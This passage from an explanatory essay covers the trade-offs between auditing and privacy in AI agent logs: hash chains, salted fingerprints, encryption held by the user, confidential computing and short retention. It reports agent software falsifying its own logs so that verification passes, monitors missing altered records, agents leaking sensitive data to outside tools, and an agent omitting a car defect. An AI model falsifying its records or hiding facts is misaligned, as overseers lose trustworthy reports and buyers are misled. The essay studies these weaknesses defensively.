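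They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Fingerprinting the entries in batches of 100 caught those changes too, but the system could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log only when it had published the batch fingerprints outside. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing them on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 steps. They mostly tested simulated agents, so real costs will differ, but cost is unlikely to stop a provider from doing this.

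### What the fingerprints cannot show

A chain can prove that nobody has changed an entry since its fingerprint reached an outsider, but not that the entry was true when it was written or that the software recorded everything.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by making a coding agent's software falsify its own log. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28. They also examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

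Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted the model's tool calls from its logs in 19 of 28 runs, though the researchers had not interfered with it. A selling agent with that fault could lose the step at which it left out the gearbox. The honest seller's log would then pass every check but lack the proof the seller needed.

Dai and colleagues' solution was a second record that the agent's software could not alter. It captured the messages between the software and the model, the programs the agent started, and the files that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 false logs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

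This success is awkward for users because the second record was close to another full copy of the log. It had to be slightly larger than the log it checked. In the car sale, it would contain the remark about the gearbox, and the police and the buyer's lawyer would have another record to search.

Overseers can answer many questions with a much narrower second record. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this record should hold only the fields needed to check a specific claim. In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three such emails with attachments, but the firm's mail server shows four from the agent's account. An auditor can find this discrepancy without reading any of the emails.

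In the car example, the claim might be that the agent posts only listings the seller has approved. An overseer could check this by comparing a fingerprint of the text on the screen when the seller tapped "post" with a fingerprint of the published listing, along with the time of each. If the fingerprints match, the seller approved exactly what the buyer saw. Zhao proposes that a service outside the agent's control record the approval, because an agent that records its own permissions can get them wrong.

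This check would not show whether the agent had hidden a defect. To learn that, someone or something has to compare the listing with what the seller said about the car. Zhao accepts that structured records cannot show whether an agent followed a rule that depends on meaning, such as a rule against disclosing identifying information.

A study by Dai and colleagues offers some evidence of how much overseers would lose without a readable record. Three AI models that read the record of an agent's coding work correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. With only the finished code, they did so in 17% or less. But these records contained no private remarks, so an overseer might learn nearly as much from the agent's actions alone. Reading was also a poor way to catch falsified records. One of the models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, and a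 panel of human readers did worse.

### Fingerprints of words held elsewhere

A provider can keep the chain without storing the text. It could store a fingerprint of the seller's remark about the gearbox and leave the remark on the seller's phone. If the seller later produced the text in court, an expert could recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matched the stored one.

An ordinary fingerprint can reveal what a user typed and who typed it. "Leave that out" is short and common, so a lawyer who had its fingerprint could try thousands of likely phrases until one matched. Police could ask the provider for every account whose log contained the fingerprint of a particular prompt, which would make reverse warrants easy to answer. A salt prevents both. It is a long random number that the phone generates for each message and hashes with the text, so the provider stores H(salt, text). Two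 people who type the same words then have different fingerprints, and nobody can test a guess without the salt. *Mandato* (2026) proposes storing sensitive details in agent logs as fingerprints, so that someone can disclose the details later without anyone keeping personal data in bulk.

A user's own copy is much more useful if the provider holds a fingerprint of it. A file on the seller's phone proves little by itself, since the seller could have typed "the gearbox slips" after the buyer complained. A fingerprint that the provider received on the day of the sale proves that the words existed that day. It would help even the honest seller whose agent never mentioned the gearbox in any draft, and who would have no proof with a leaner log.

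The seller could also reveal only some entries, which engineers call selective disclosure. The software combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then keeps pairing the results until one fingerprint represents the whole batch. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the seller supplies the entry and about seven fingerprints. The buyer's lawyer could then verify the remark about the gearbox without learning anything about the dentist.

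A dishonest seller might open the entry "the gearbox slips" and keep the entry "leave that out" closed. But the entries are numbered, so the buyer's lawyer would notice one missing between two open ones and could ask the judge to order the seller to open it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log, partly for privacy, and encrypt each entry with its own key. An auditor looking into three steps out of 1,000 gets three keys and can't work out the others. But the keys for each batch all come from one batch key, and the researchers acknowledge that an auditor who got that key through a subpoena could open the whole batch. The scheme therefore limits what a cooperative audit reveals, but gives little protection if a court demands the whole log.

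### Keys and hardware that shut out the provider

A provider could encrypt the stored log with a key that only the user holds. The provider could not read the log, but the user could unlock it on any device that had the key. OpenAI's long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages this way, which it believes would make private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. According to Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025), the company also said that automated systems might still pass messages involving serious threats to a small team of its staff.

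Encrypting the stored log doesn't hide the words while the model is using them. A messaging company can carry a message it can't read, but a model has to read the seller's request to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that a chatbot's provider is often one end of the conversation. Features such as long-term memory also need the provider to have access to earlier messages.

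Confidential computing is an attempt to solve this with hardware. A special processor keeps the data it is working on isolated and encrypted, so the people who run the machine can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the software that is running. The device connects only if that software is a trusted version. This check is called remote attestation.

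Apple uses Private Cloud Compute to run AI requests on its servers without making the data broadly available to the company. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. The system uses confidential computing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as an early version for businesses, with no announced price.

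Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads the company's work on private infrastructure, writes in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the remaining challenges include appeals, incidents and software updates. If the software wrongly flags a customer for misuse, the customer may have to reveal the conversation to correct the mistake. With every update, someone has to decide whether devices should trust the new version.

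The hardware has a more basic limit for agents because it protects data only while the data stays inside it, and most of an agent's useful work involves sending data out, such as a listing to a marketplace site or a payment to a bank.

### Short retention and automated checks

A simpler approach is to keep a readable log for a few weeks and then delete it. Deleting it doesn't have to break the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the software erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and the outcome of each decision. An auditor could still confirm that the agent asked for approval on a certain date, but nobody could recover what the seller had typed.

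How short the retention period can be depends on what overseers are looking for. They can check a spending limit in one step, but some dangers appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's head of product policy gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and immediately discarding it is therefore not enough.

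OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals are more alike than the companies' disagreement suggests. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, keeps conversations on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across the conversations, and according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company learns only the type and severity of a problem. The exception is suspected images of child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review. Anthropic's system, announced in September, also lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Its software analyses recent traffic and sends any warnings directly to the customer.

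In both systems, readable conversations still exist somewhere for a while. An industry analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) points out that software cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, and that deleting the provider's copy leaves the customer to investigate.

That arrangement suits a bank that wants to supervise its staff, but not the car sale, where the software's customer is the seller. If the software noticed "leave that out" and warned only the seller who typed it, the buyer would be no better off unless the warning deterred the seller, which it might if the seller hadn't realised that the omission could be fraud.

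The seller couldn't use OpenAI's system yet, because it is for businesses and developers and doesn't cover personal ChatGPT plans. Developers who build agents also face limits, because OpenAI's guide to its data controls lists its agents service as ineligible for zero data retention. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from the service for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and stores the agent's working data until the developer deletes it.

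A provider may need only a sample to find faults in the agent itself. Suppose the provider's software reads the text of 1,000 randomly chosen car sales, counts those in which the agent left out a defect the seller had mentioned, and then deletes the text. If it counts 20, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%, which is precise enough to show that the agent needs fixing. The provider could give a regulator that figure without sharing any seller's words.

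A sample is much worse at finding individual wrongdoing. If the provider checks one sale in 100, it has a 1% chance of checking the one with the faulty gearbox. A scam that occurs once in 100,000 sales will probably not be among the 1,000 it checks.

### Four designs for the car sale

The table compares four of the many ways providers could combine these techniques and shows what each would give the people with an interest in the log.

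| Design | Overseer | Buyer | Police | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full readable log at the provider | Everything, including the seller's words | The relevant part, usually through the seller | Everything a warrant to the provider covers | What the provider lets users export |
| Actions at the provider, words on the user's device | Drafts, listing, approvals and fingerprints | The actions, plus the words if the seller still has them | Actions from the provider, words only from the device | The words, with proof of when they existed |
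| Everything encrypted to the user, fingerprints at the provider | The number and times of entries, and proof that nobody changed them | What a court can make the seller open | Unreadable data from the provider, the rest only through the user | The whole log, unless the key is lost |
| Brief retention with aggregate statistics | Error rates across many sales | The log, if someone saves it before deletion | The log, if they act before deletion | Little old data to worry about, but no proof |

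The full readable log is the most useful to an overseer, who can recheck old sales after a new kind of fault is found. It would also settle disputes over what the seller typed, if the software recorded everything. But police can get the seller's file from the provider, and a thief can steal it along with everyone else's. Fingerprints on the phone would at least stop the provider from secretly editing the file if the provider were sued.

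Splitting the log seems better for a sale like this one. If the agent dropped the gearbox from a later draft, the provider's record of the drafts would show it. If the agent never mentioned the gearbox, an honest seller could open the remark on the phone and prove its date. A dishonest seller could delete "leave that out", but the provider's fingerprint would show that a message had existed just before the listing went up. A judge could punish the seller for deleting it after the buyer threatened to sue.

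The overseer would see that the listing left out the gearbox but not whether the seller had asked for that. Software on the phone could check this by comparing the listing with the seller's remarks, and send the provider only a count of unrequested omissions. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that does a related job on the user's side. Several AI models read an agent's privacy policy and vote on what it permits, and the tool then checks where the agent sends data while it works. Zheng, Chen and Hu found that many agents, including some that ran on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, would pass highly sensitive data such as Social Security numbers to outside tools, and their tool blocked those transfers.

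A dishonest user could switch such software off or feed it false information. A provider looking for faults in its own agent can still learn about them from honest users, but it would need another way to catch the dishonest ones.

If the provider held only encrypted entries and fingerprints, an overseer could confirm that nobody had altered the log but could learn almost nothing about how the agent behaved. The provider could ask users to open their logs for research, but those who agreed might not be typical. The user would be well protected against a warrant served on the provider and would have strong evidence for a claim against the provider. But if a seller lost the key, neither the seller nor the buyer could use that evidence.

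If logs are kept only briefly, they may be gone by the time a dispute arises. The buyer found the fault after two weeks, when a seven-day log would already have been deleted. A 30-day log would still exist, and the buyer would have about two weeks to get someone to save it. Overseers would have reliable figures for common faults, but an honest seller accused two months later would have no proof.

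### What a provider cannot read

If a provider can't read a conversation, it can't give the text to an opponent's lawyer, the police or a thief. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, presents this as a practical substitute for a new legal privilege. This approach has a clear advantage over a privilege or a use restriction, because users don't have to wait for legislators or hope that a judge will interpret the rule generously.

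The protection has to come from the system's design, not just from a promise. OpenAI's guide describes one arrangement in which the company keeps customers' content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". This keeps curious employees from reading the logs, but a court could still order OpenAI to produce them. If only the customer held the key, OpenAI would have nothing readable to produce.

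The International Center for Law & Economics acknowledges that copies on the user's device can still be obtained. The Missouri and Michigan cases showed that this is a serious weakness, because splitting the log, or encrypting it so that only the user can read it, would make the user's phone the main place to find the most damaging words. The phone could delete them after a set time, but then the honest seller would lose the proof too. Whether police can force a suspect to unlock the phone depends on where the suspect lives.

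A court can also order a provider to start keeping data, as one did with OpenAI in 2025, so a short retention period protects users only until such an order. A system that prevents the provider from reading users' words is harder to undo, because the provider would have to change its software rather than just stop deleting data. A government could still press for that change. Users' devices could detect it if they checked which software the provider was running and if whoever approves new versions was not under the same pressure.

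Some misuse is much harder to find without a readable file. If only the user could have opened the log, OpenAI's staff could not have read the Tumbler Ridge suspect's stored chats. An automated alert would have given them only a category and a severity score on which to decide whether to warn the police. A fraudulent car sale is easier to detect than a threat mentioned only to an AI model, because the listing is public and the buyer will eventually complain, while the threat leaves no evidence outside the chat.
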